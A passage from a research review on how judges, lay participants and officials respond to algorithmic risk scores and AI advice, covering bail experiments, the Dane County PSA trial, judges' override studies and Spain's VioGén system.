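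This is less damning than it sounds, because a prediction can be sound even when the outcome goes against it. If a score of 30 per cent is right, three in ten defendants with that score will break the terms of their release, and nobody can tell from their profiles which ones. But participants were also unable to judge how accurate the score had been over all the cases they had seen, even in the group that learned the outcome of each case before starting the next.

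The racial pattern appeared under every presentation, though in some it could have been due to chance. When people saw the plain score and it was higher than the usual estimate, *I* was 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants.

In a separate bail experiment, *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (2019), Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi found that machine advice had only a small effect on lay people's predictions. One possible reason for the contrast is that they asked a yes-or-no question, whether a defendant would reoffend. Advice can shift a percentage estimate slightly, but it changes a yes-or-no answer only if it moves the person far enough to switch from one answer to the other.

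### A better estimate or a heavier weight

Participants in the 2019 experiments only estimated risk, but a judge has to decide what to do about it. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) describes two earlier experiments in which people sentenced defendants in simulated cases. In the first, 83 law students gave a high-risk defendant a longer sentence and a low-risk defendant a shorter one when they saw a risk score. In the second, 340 judges who saw a score were more likely to incarcerate a poor defendant and less likely to incarcerate a well-off one.

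Neither result shows whether the score changed people's estimates of risk or how much weight they gave to risk. To tell these apart, a researcher needs to know how risky each defendant seemed to the person deciding. Researchers can ask, but the question itself makes people think about risk, whether or not they have seen a score.

Green and Chen avoided this by putting the two questions to different people. Of their 2,140 participants, 1,040 considered bail and 1,100 considered government loans for home improvements. Green and Chen randomly assigned each participant to see a score or not, and to either estimate risk or make decisions. About a quarter estimated the risk for 40 people each. The others decided on 30 people each, choosing to detain or release a defendant, or to approve or reject a loan. The score was a percentage and came with no recommendation. To approximate the risk that deciders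 perceived in a defendant, Green and Chen averaged the estimators' answers for that defendant. They used estimates made with the score for deciders who had seen it, and estimates made without it for deciders who had not.

They then worked out how the chance of detention rose with perceived risk. If *R* is perceived risk in units of 10 percentage points, the log-odds of detention were

without the score: –2.74 + 0.60*R*

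with the score: –3.88 + 0.87*R*

The score changed people's estimates of risk and also made their detention decisions depend more strongly on those estimates. The two equations give the same chance of detention at a perceived risk of about 42 per cent. Below that, defendants with the same perceived risk were less likely to be detained when the score was provided, and above it they were more likely to be. With the score, the chance of detention fell from about 28 per cent to 22 at a perceived risk of 30 per cent, and rose from about 70 per cent to 79 at a perceived risk of 60 per cent.

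With loans, the score made people more cautious at nearly every level of perceived risk. An applicant judged to have a 30 per cent risk of default had an 8.7 per cent chance of rejection without the score and an 18.8 per cent chance with it. The score also lowered estimators' average estimate of default risk from 38.5 to 24.3 per cent, but the overall rejection rate went from 22.1 to 23.1 per cent, a change that could be due to chance.

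In the bail cases, people who saw the score detained 42.1 per cent of defendants, compared with 44.5 per cent for people who didn't. But Green and Chen report that the gap between Black and white detention rates grew from 8.8 to 10.4 percentage points. The averages per defendant in the same passage imply a smaller increase, from 9.0 to 9.6 points, presumably because they weight the cases differently. By either measure, detention rates fell for both groups, but they fell more for white defendants.

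Green and Chen simulated decisions for more than 4,000 defendants and loan applicants to find out how much of this came from the heavier weight on risk. In one version the score changed only people's estimates of risk, and in the other it also changed how much weight they gave those estimates.

| Simulated result | Score changes estimates only | Score also changes the weight on risk |
|---|---|---|
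| Gap between Black and white detention rates | 5.6 points | 7.5 points |
| Detention of defendants who would have caused no trouble | 27.4% | 24.2% |
| Bail decisions that fit the defendant's later conduct | 57.7% | 60.4% |
| Loan applications rejected | 14.9% | 23.2% |
| Loan decisions that fit the borrower's later conduct | 75.6% | 70.7% |

The heavier weight on risk added 1.9 points to the racial gap because people saw Black defendants as riskier on average, so fewer of them were in the range where the score made detention less likely. But the same shift reduced detention for both groups and brought bail decisions closer to what defendants went on to do. A court might welcome the shift if it mainly wants fewer people in jail, but not if it mainly wants equal treatment. Green and Chen object that no legislature chose the new balance.

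Participants did not seem to notice the change. Those who had seen the score based their decisions more on risk than those who had not, but expressed less support for doing so. This raises doubts about the ruling in *Loomis*, which relies on people knowing how a score affects their decisions.

The design's weak point is that it uses estimators' risk estimates to stand in for the risk deciders perceived. Only estimators could earn up to a dollar extra for accuracy. If deciders took less notice of the score than estimators did, they may have kept believing that loan applicants were risky, and in the analysis this would look like a heavier weight on risk. This could explain much of the loan result. It explains the bail result less convincingly, because deciders there did change how often they detained people.

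### Planted errors

Measuring how often people catch an AI's errors requires wrong answers that a careful person could recognise, which predictions about defendants don't provide. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) instead showed 2,784 people ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the AI's answers themselves. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

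Participants caught 82 per cent of the errors when the AI's figure had wrong digits, and about 77 per cent when it came from the wrong year or category. But they caught only 31 per cent when they had to understand the rules on which emissions count, although those rules were on every screen. On another table the AI's figure was right, but people needed to know about two methods of accounting for emissions to see why, and only 21 per cent accepted it. Poor knowledge of the subject led to both missed errors and false overrides, and greater suspicion of the AI would have prevented only the missed errors.

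Beck and colleagues randomly varied three conditions. For one of these, half of the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's, which made overriding it more work. As the incentive account predicts, these participants rejected fewer figures, and so missed more errors. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher in the simple comparison, at 68 per cent against 66, and no different in a fuller statistical model.

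Neither of the other two conditions made a clear difference. A bonus of 75 pence for the most accurate tenth of participants did not improve accuracy, perhaps because it was small and few people expected to win it, or because participants were already doing their best. It also didn't matter whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong, which counts against the idea that early failures put people off a system, at least over ten tables.

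Participants' attitudes to AI mattered more. A week earlier, 1,230 of them had answered a survey on how they felt about AI and automation. Those who were more favourable missed more errors and were less accurate overall, while the sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more right answers. The experiment did not assign these attitudes at random, and sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways, so an agency that made its staff more sceptical would not necessarily get the same results.

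In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, of similar age, who had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, half of which was wrong, from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

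Kahn and colleagues looked at the easier trials, in which participants could check the AI's advice against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these trials, and members of the public did so in 9.0 per cent. When the AI's advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

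Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and familiarity with AI explain the difference, though they say they cannot prove it. Another possible explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. In practice trials they got 77 per cent of answers right, against the public's 52. Guessing would get 50 per cent, so many members of the public had little judgement of their own to rely on, and it made sense for them to take advice. The adjustment for practice scores may not remove the effect of this gap in skill, because each score comes from only five trials. Timing may also have played a part, since the public took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets.

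The reported rates of rejecting right advice were similar, at 44.4 per cent of trials for cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public. These figures probably overstate how much good advice people refused, because participants counted as following the advice only if they changed their answer. The cadets' total of 516 trials is about what one would get by including every easier trial with AI advice. If it does include them all, some trials counted as rejections were ones in which the advice confirmed an answer that was already right.

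The comparison between the AI and the human analyst is easier to interpret, because participants were randomly assigned to one or the other. Cadets changed their answers in 6.5 per cent of trials with AI advice and 6.1 per cent with human advice. Members of the public changed theirs in 12.1 per cent with AI advice and 11.1 per cent with human advice. Neither difference is statistically significant. Cadets switched more often when the source had been through extensive testing (8.5 per cent of trials) than when it was still in testing (4.6 per cent).

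### Explanations and trust

Designers often add an explanation to a recommendation so that the reviewer can tell when it is wrong. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants answered once, saw an AI's recommendation, and answered again. About half of them also saw which features of the car had pushed the AI towards its answer. The AI had been 98 per cent accurate, but the researchers altered some of its input so that half of its recommendations were wrong.

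On average, participants abandoned a right answer for the AI's wrong one about once in the 12 cases (0.995 times) and corrected a wrong answer on its advice 0.6 times, so the advice made them slightly less accurate overall. People who found the AI more transparent changed their answers more often in both directions. They also tended to trust its competence more and to hold it more responsible for the outcome, and people with either attitude were more likely to follow wrong advice. Among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible, those who found it more transparent followed wrong advice less. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can help people scrutinise advice while also making them more willing to defer to it.

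Their experiment supports only part of this conclusion. It randomly assigned who saw an explanation, so it is reasonable to conclude that explanations made the AI seem more transparent. But it did not randomly assign participants' views of the AI's transparency and competence. Someone inclined to trust machines may rate an AI as clear and also follow its advice, without the first causing the second. The direct correlation between seeing an explanation and following wrong advice was 0.105, too weak in a sample of 200 to rule out chance. A regulator should not infer from this that explanations harm decisions, and there is even less sign that they helped.

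### Biased advice and selective adherence

A hiring manager who sees one shortlist at a time is unlikely to notice that an AI favours one race. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how people choose in that position. They had 528 people screen résumés for 16 occupations, with names and memberships that suggested whether a candidate was white, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Participants worked without an AI, with a simulated AI that had no racial preference, or with one that favoured a particular group.

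Participants chose candidates of all groups at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one. When the AI favoured a group, they favoured it too, in up to 90 per cent of cases. The comparison with the neutral AI shows that the bias in the recommendations made the difference, not simply the presence of an AI. In some circumstances, even participants who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant were susceptible to them.

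The 90 per cent figure is the top of a range, not an average. The researchers had also controlled the résumés for quality, so participants may often have had no strong reason to prefer one candidate. A high rate of agreement here is therefore weaker evidence of careless checking than the same rate would be in the flight task, where students had gauges that showed the advice was wrong. Using a recommendation to break a tie is harmless in a single case, but it becomes discrimination when the recommendations always favour the same group.

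Wilson and colleagues gave people biased advice and found that they followed it. Selective adherence can distort decisions even when the advice is unbiased. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for selective adherence in three experiments in the Netherlands, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). They gave participants a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that should have made them doubt the prediction.

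The 605 participants in the first experiment were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second experiment, with 904 participants, had the same result. It also showed selective adherence, meaning that participants followed a prediction more readily when it matched a stereotype about the group concerned, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. In the third, 1,345 civil servants again did not defer more to the algorithm than to the expert, but they showed no selective adherence.

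Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran that last experiment shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That may be right, but they could not compare these civil servants with others who had never heard of the scandal. Officials might also differ from the public because of their training, or because they know what answer an employer would want. One of the two tests found selective adherence, which makes it a real possibility that a court or agency could look for in its records, but the experiments do not establish it as a general habit of officials.

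They tested for automation bias by asking whether people defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert. The answer was no, much as it was for the cadets. Skitka and colleagues, who did find automation bias, had compared students who had an automated aid with students who had no advice. Both results can hold if people rely too heavily on advice from any source they consider competent. In that case, telling staff that a machine is fallible addresses only part of the problem, because a caseworker who stopped trusting the software might put the same trust in a colleague's note on the file.

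### Stakes, expertise and habit

Random assignment shows that the advice changed these participants' decisions. Judges may respond to it differently, partly because more is at stake. Green and Chen's bail participants earned a few dollars, and their decisions sent no one to jail. Higher stakes might make judges check the advice more carefully, but fear of blame might also make detention look safer to them. It is therefore hard to say whether the experiments overstate or understate the effect of advice on judges.

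The participants also differ from professionals in expertise. Green and Chen defend using lay participants, arguing that judges show many of the same biases as other people and that earlier lay experiments produced racial patterns like those in real courts. They accept that professionals are likely to differ in important ways, such as how they feel about their own autonomy. Beck and colleagues' results suggest that knowledge of the rules also matters, since their participants did worst where the task required it. An experienced benefits officer would probably catch more of those errors than a layperson, but might also be quicker to overrule a system that was right.

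None of these experiments could reproduce the habits that form with long use. Green and Chen's participants judged at most 40 cases, usually in about 20 minutes, and saw the score for the first time that day. A judge may see the same instrument every week for years and form a view of it from cases that nobody follows up.

The advice was also wrong far more often than an agency would tolerate. It was wrong in four of the seven tables that Beck and colleagues scored, and in half of the cases that the cadets and the car valuers saw. Such frequent errors give people a reason to keep checking, so staff may catch a smaller share of errors in offices where errors are rare. But studying rare errors takes many more participants or cases. If the AI had been wrong in 1 per cent of cases, about nine in ten of Beck and colleagues' participants would have finished their ten tables without seeing an error.

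## Judges with risk scores: field trials and court records

Several teams have studied judges who use risk scores on real defendants. The researchers can't plant wrong answers in a bail court, as experimenters do online, so they estimate indirectly how many errors a judge catches. They find that judges often depart from the scores. In the one study that evaluated judges' overrides, most judges made decisions worse by overriding.

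### From nine facts to a recommendation

Researchers funded by Arnold Ventures, an American foundation, finished developing the PSA in 2013. They wanted a tool that would work anywhere in the United States without an interview with the person arrested, so court staff fill it in from criminal justice databases. Most of the nine factors concern past convictions and missed court dates. The others include age and the current charge. None of the nine is race or gender.

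*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) explains how the scores are calculated. Each factor, sometimes in combination with another, is worth a whole number of points. The points convert into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest, plus a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent offence. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the developers appear to have taken the points from a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, and rounded them to make scoring easier.

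A separate formula, the Decision Making Framework, combines the scores with local policy, law and resources to produce a recommendation for the judge. The scoring is the same everywhere, but each jurisdiction can write its own framework, so two counties could give the same person identical scores and opposite recommendations. A bad recommendation may therefore come from a poor estimate of risk or from a county that set the wrong cutoffs.

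### The trial in Dane County

Dane County, Wisconsin, began using the PSA in 2017, and the Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School ran a randomised trial there from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived. In even-numbered cases, staff gave the judge a printout with the scores, the recommendation, and the person's age and criminal history; in odd-numbered cases, the judge got no printout. Only the clerk knew which number was coming next, so prosecutors couldn't steer a case into either group.

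A hearing usually took three to seven minutes. The judge, called a commissioner in Dane County, read a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and heard from a prosecutor and a public defender. The judge then chose mainly between a signature bond, which lets defendants go home on a promise to return, and cash bail, which they must deposit first. Wisconsin's procedure for holding someone without bail was too cumbersome to use in practice, so a judge who wanted to keep someone in jail had to set a high cash bail.

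The main analyses cover the first cases of 1,891 people from the trial's first 12 months. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) compared the judges' decisions with the PSA's recommendations in both groups. Staff calculated a recommendation for every case, even when the judge never saw it.

| | No printout | Printout |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
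| PSA recommended cash bail, judge set a signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| PSA recommended a signature bond, judge set cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| All departures from the recommendation | 30.1% | 24.5% |
| Judge set cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Judges who saw the PSA in this trial followed it in 75.5 per cent of cases, according to the counts, so they overrode it in about a quarter. People sometimes cite the trial as showing an override rate of about 30 per cent, but that figure comes from the group without the printout, where the judges had no recommendation to override. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi make a similar mistake when they write that judges who saw the PSA followed it 70 per cent of the time.

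Judges who did not see the printout still matched its recommendation 70 per cent of the time. Seeing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, to 75.5 per cent. An agency that knew only the second figure could easily mistake coincidental agreement for deference.

The printout did make some decisions more lenient and others stricter. When the PSA recommended cash bail, judges set a signature bond anyway in 57 per cent of cases without the printout and 48 per cent with it. When it recommended a signature bond, they set cash bail anyway in 15 per cent of cases without the printout and 11 per cent with it. These shifts cancelled out, and 705 people in each group got a signature bond. In a slightly larger set of 2,262 arrests, Greiner and colleagues also found that judges became more lenient towards people with low scores and stricter towards people with high ones, a change they describe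 as mild but statistically significant. Bail also varied less from case to case among people whose judges had the printout. Green and Chen's simulated bail decisions had shifted in much the same way.

The published version of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) assesses whether these changes made the decisions better, and defines an error by what the person would do on a signature bond. A judge makes one kind of error by giving a signature bond to someone who is then arrested for a new crime, and another by setting cash bail for someone who would not have been arrested for a new crime on a signature bond. Nobody can count the second kind, because nobody knows how people given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond.

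Random assignment makes it possible to measure the change in needless bail without counting it. Both groups should contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble. If the printout leads judges to give signature bonds to more of these people, it must also lead them to set needless bail for fewer, by the same amount. The counts that Imai and colleagues published from an early version of the data show how this works:

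| Share of all cases | No printout | Printout | Change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new arrest | 22.38% | 21.31% | –1.07 points |
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 52.39% | 53.06% | –0.67 points (less needless bail) |
| Total | | | –1.74 points |

A fall of 1.74 points could easily be due to chance. With updated data and adjustments for the facts of each case, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in errors overall or by race or sex. They call their estimates relatively precise, but a simple calculation from the counts above gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall in errors of about 9 points to a rise of 5.5 points. A dramatic effect is therefore unlikely, but the trial does not rule out one large enough to matter to a court.

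Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated how the PSA would have done if it alone had decided every case. They could calculate only a range, because no cases in the trial were decided that way. Even so, the PSA would clearly have imposed more needless cash bail than the judges did, with no clear difference in how many people were released and then arrested. It recommended cash bail in 36 per cent of cases, and the judges set it in 25 per cent.

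Whether the judges without the printout or the PSA alone would do better overall depends on how bad each error is. If needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who is then arrested, the judges did better than the PSA would have done. Below that ratio the data are inconclusive, and the PSA was not clearly better under any weighting that Ben-Michael and colleagues tried.

The judges were a safeguard in one sense, because they spared people bail that the PSA recommended. But they would have done so even without seeing its output, and seeing it did not noticeably improve their choice of which recommendations to reject. Much of the PSA's harshness may also come from Dane County's framework, which the county could revise without changing the scores.

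The printouts were also available when judges reviewed bail later in a case, but few judges looked at them. Greiner and colleagues interviewed one judge who did. He used the two scores and the records behind them, but gave little weight to the recommendation. He also gave little weight to the violence flag, because he didn't know how the tool calculated it.

All these results are interim. They cover about 40 per cent of the trial's cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method. The lab has since completed a final report, which Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) summarised in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*.

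### Grading overrides when nobody sees the outcome

In a court where every judge already has the score, researchers have no group without it to compare. They then face the full selective labels problem, because they can see how defendants behave on release only for those the judge released. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of the 80 miss court or get arrested. Researchers can't tell from the records whether all of the other 20 would have done the same, in which case the judge was right to jail them, or none would have, in which case jailing them was unnecessary.

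Judges may have jailed some people because of something nobody recorded, such as a threat made in the courtroom. A researcher who assumed that jailed people would have behaved like released people with the same recorded facts would then be wrong in exactly the cases where a good judge can improve on a decision based on those facts alone.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city uses its own tool, which, like the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), gives two scores from 1 to 6. The tool recommends detention for everyone who scores 6 for risk of new crime, about 16 per cent of cases. Judges overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of the recommendations to detain, or 18 per cent of all recommendations.

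Angelova and colleagues began by separating accuracy from leniency. If a judge releases 85 per cent of defendants, they ask what would have happened if the court had instead released the 85 per cent with the lowest scores. Their measure is

Δ = *M*(judge) – *M*(algorithm)

where *M* is the share of released defendants who miss court or are arrested again, at the same release rate. A judge who merely wants to jail more people than the tool's designers did, but agrees with the tool about who is riskier, gets a Δ of zero. If Δ is positive, the judge chose the wrong people to release.

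*M*(judge) is in the court records. *M*(algorithm) is harder to find, because it depends partly on how people with low scores whom judges jailed would have behaved if released. To estimate it, Angelova and colleagues used the court's rota, which gave defendants whichever judge was on shift. This is close to random, so all the judges saw similar people. If one judge released nearly everyone with a low score, that judge's cases show how the whole low-score group behaves when released. Where no judge was quite that lenient, Angelova and colleagues plotted the judges' misconduct rates against their release rates and extended the trend line to a release rate of 100 per cent.

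If the judges had released everyone, an estimated 14.7 per cent of defendants would have missed court or been arrested. The actual rate among those they released was 15.9 per cent, so this group seems to have behaved slightly worse than the full set of defendants would have.

After allowing for chance, Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done at the same release rate, and 10 per cent did better. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. About 69 per cent of the judges would have done better by choosing at random whom to release.

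These figures depend heavily on the trend line. Without using the rota, Angelova and colleagues could say only that between 0 and 98 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm. The comparison with random choice is shaky, because the 69 per cent has a standard error of 14 points. The comparison with the algorithm is firmer, because the share was still 87 per cent when they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and made the assumption most favourable to the other judges about everyone beyond that point. They got similar results when they counted only violent crime, so the weaker judges were probably not just concentrating on the most serious risks.

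These results seem to contradict those from Dane County, where the judges did better than the PSA at avoiding needless bail. But the two studies covered different tools and courts, and they also made different comparisons. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared judges with the PSA's actual recommendations, which were stricter than the judges' decisions. Angelova and colleagues had the algorithm release as many people as each judge did, so they compared only the choice of whom to release. A judge can be worse than a tool at ranking defendants by risk and still make fewer harsh errors than the tool's recommendations would, if the county sets the risk threshold for bail too low.

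### What the better judges knew

Angelova and colleagues could sort the judges into a group that probably beat the algorithm and a group that probably didn't, although they couldn't measure each judge's performance precisely enough to name the best. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for noise.

Both groups overrode the tool about equally often, at similar scores, and for defendants with similar records, so no one could have told them apart by their agreement rates alone. The same was true of the deferential and discerning judges in the table of 1,000 bail cases.

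The stronger and weaker judges differed in how they used information that the tool didn't use. Judges in this city usually decided before the hearing, from a written report, so Angelova and colleagues could see most of what the judges saw. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people who had no telephone number or had an out-of-state address, although each is a weak predictor of misconduct. They were also more likely to release people accused of violence against an adult, and people for whom a court officer had noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a witness, even though both facts predict misconduct.

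In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances when setting bail, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were 9.9 percentage points more likely to demand money bail. The better judges more often required supervision or drug or alcohol treatment.

The weaker judges also became stricter with unrelated defendants after hearing a case in which someone already on pretrial release had been arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime. Their release rate for those unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed.

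In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's terms, the better judges picked out *U*, the useful facts missing from the tool, and the weaker ones added ε, the noise. Angelova and colleagues tested this by training a computer model to imitate each group's decisions from the recorded facts alone. The better judges did better than the model of their decisions, so whatever else they used must have helped. The weaker judges did worse than theirs, so replacing them with that model would have improved the court's decisions.

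The study offers little help in identifying the better judges in advance. Years of experience, party, race, sex and a law degree made no clear difference. Former police officers were 24.6 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but that was the only significant result, and with eight characteristics tested, it could well be chance.

### Ignored advice and uneven overrides

A judge who ignores risk scores avoids deferring to them, but can make more errors than the system would alone. In the earlier example, the system gets 100 of 1,000 bail cases wrong. Suppose a judge ignores every score, gets 150 cases wrong, and is just as likely to err where the system is right as where it is wrong. This judge will decide 85 of the system's 100 errors correctly and 135 of its 900 right answers wrongly. The judge therefore overrides 22 per cent of recommendations and has a catch rate of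 85 per cent, compared with the attentive judge's 60 per cent, but still makes 50 more errors than the system would have made alone.

A judge who checks nothing can therefore still have a high catch rate. In that case, the county pays for the tool and legislators believe that a person and a machine are checking each other, but defendants get the same decisions they would have got without it.

New York City's courts come close to this for serious charges. The city's Release Assessment estimates how likely a person is to return to court and recommends whether to release them on their own recognizance (without bail or other conditions). The Data Collaborative for Justice, a research group, examined 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023 in *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*. Its *Release Assessment Report* (2025) gives the first two columns of figures below. The last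 column is the smallest possible share of release recommendations that judges overrode, which assumes that they released only people the tool recommended releasing.

| Charge | Tool recommended release | Judges released | Least share of release recommendations overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 79% | 25% | 68% |
| Nonviolent felony | 77% | 42% | 45% |
| Misdemeanour | 92% | 78% | 15% |

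The tool predicts only whether people will come back to court, and a judge may be thinking about the alleged victim, so these figures don't show that the judges were wrong. When judges reject at least two-thirds of the release recommendations in violent felony cases, they are probably assessing something different from what the tool predicts, and it is hard to see how either the tool's predictions or the judges' decisions could be used to correct the other.

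*What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024), a study for the research institute RAND, compared judges by how often they followed a risk assessment tool's recommendations. When the tool recommended release, 15 per cent of judges followed it less than 40 per cent of the time, and 22 per cent more than 70 per cent of the time. The judges who complied most released over three times as many defendants as those who complied least, yet the defendants assigned to them were no more likely to reoffend. Racial disparities in detention were also smaller among judges who complied more.

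Judges who overrode the tool often did so because they penalised criminal history and serious charges more than it did. The score already counts criminal history, so some of these judges may have counted it twice, as Green and Chen's online participants seem to have done with prior arrests.

Anwar and colleagues conclude that if the least compliant judges followed the tool more often, courts could release more people without making the public less safe. This is plausible and fits the results from the mid-Atlantic city, where judges who released more people did not see higher misconduct rates. But the researchers compared different judges and did not observe what happens when a reluctant judge is told to comply. The characteristics they recorded explained only half of the variation in compliance. Judges who comply often may also be better at setting conditions of release, a skill that other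 judges would not gain from an order to follow the tool.

Overrides can also favour some defendants over others. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2024 study by Stevenson and Doleac of a tool that Virginia introduced in 2003 to divert low-risk offenders from prison. Judges were more lenient than the tool advised towards some defendants, depending on their age, marital status and employment, and young people were among those who benefited. But Black defendants tended to receive longer sentences than the tool's advice implied.

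Some of these departures may be justified. At sentencing, unlike at a bail hearing, judges may consider what a person deserves as well as the risk of another crime. Youth tends to raise a risk score, but many people think it makes an offender less blameworthy. Stevenson and Doleac's simulation suggests that if judges had always followed the tool's advice on diversion, sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have been slightly higher.

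A pattern in which Black defendants benefit less from judges' discretion is much harder to defend. A safeguard that corrects harsh recommendations mainly for white defendants leaves Black defendants with a larger share of the system's errors, even if the total number of errors falls. But Angelova and colleagues estimate that about a third of the judges they studied produced smaller racial gaps than the algorithm would have among people with the same underlying risk of misconduct. The judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to be fairer.

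### Does the evidence rule out over-reliance?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that judges do not over-rely on risk scores. They base this on the lack of a clear effect in Dane County, the high override rates in three of the studies above, and the decline in the tool's influence over time in Virginia. They think that decline should reassure lawyers who fear automation bias.

Judges don't usually seem to rubber-stamp these scores. If they had been rubber-stamping the PSA in Dane County, the share of decisions that matched it would have risen to nearly 100 per cent, but it rose to 75.5 per cent. Still, this evidence supports a narrower conclusion than some readers might draw from it.

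An average can hide a recommendation's influence on close cases. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. Albright thinks the recommendation may change how much a judge risks by making a decision, which would be consistent with a fear of blame.

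Angelova and colleagues also found that release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the tool's advice switched from release to detention, although people just above and just below that line pose nearly the same risk. The drop may not be undue deference, since a county may draw the line because it wants judges to treat people on either side differently. But it shows that many judges who often override the tool also let its advice decide their close cases.

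The scores are also simple. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that most risk tools in use rely on older statistical methods, and they found only one that used advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. A judge can check a score of 4 out of 6 against the criminal record more easily than a fluent ten-page memo from an AI. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also acknowledge that the evidence comes from a few tools, nearly all in American courts.

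Larger reviews leave the effect of risk tools uncertain. A 2019 review by Viljoen and colleagues combined 22 observational studies and found that risk tools were associated with less incarceration, with an odds ratio of 0.63. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this a small reduction, though it would lower an incarceration rate of 50 per cent to about 39 per cent. More than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, so the true effect could be much smaller.

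The tool's declining effect on sentences in Virginia could mean that judges used it less because they had learned where it goes wrong, which is their job as reviewers. It is also consistent with a less comforting explanation, that judges drifted back to their old habits. In that case, the tool no longer did much, and judges had little left to check.

Judges who don't defer to a risk score may be deferring to the prosecutor instead. In Dane County, if the prosecutor agreed to a signature bond, the judge ordinarily ordered one. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study by Ebbesen and Konecni in which judges claimed to weigh many factors when setting bail but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. If prosecutors began to base their recommendations on a risk score, the score could influence judges who never read it.

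## Police, prison and child welfare staff with risk scores

American judges often override risk scores, but few other officials have their status and independence. A police officer who assesses a threatened woman, or a call worker who screens reports of child neglect, has a supervisor, a caseload and a protocol to follow. Researchers and journalists have studied several risk scores that such staff use every day. The evidence on one system is largely a single percentage, while the evidence on another includes recordings of staff discussing the score.

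### How officers' answers become a risk level

Spain launched VioGén in 2007 to help the police protect women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer interviews the woman and fills in a form of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the man used a weapon, whether his attacks or threats have escalated in the last six months, and whether she has told him she wants to leave. *The New York Times* described a version with 35 questions in a 2024 investigation, carried by The Star. The officer can also use police databases, witnesses and physical evidence.

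A formula turns the answers into a score, giving more weight to those most closely linked to repeat violence. The score puts the woman at one of five risk levels: negligible, low, medium, high or extreme. At the lowest levels she mostly gets follow-up calls, and at the highest the police may guard her around the clock. Officers also send the form and the score to the prosecutors and judges in her case (Catanzaro, 2020, *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*). The officers can raise the level by hand if they think it is too low.

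### Where the 95 per cent comes from

Critics of VioGén often say that officers keep the system's risk level in about 95 per cent of cases. The Star attributes this figure to officials. Sanz Gallardo (2026), in *AI that suggests solutions*, credits an audit by the Eticas Foundation. Catanzaro traces it to an unnamed 2014 study. All three are probably repeating one measurement. If so, it is more than a decade old and predates a large revision in 2019, when the ministry added a second calculation, for the risk of homicide, that can raise the level automatically. The number of high-risk cases then almost doubled.

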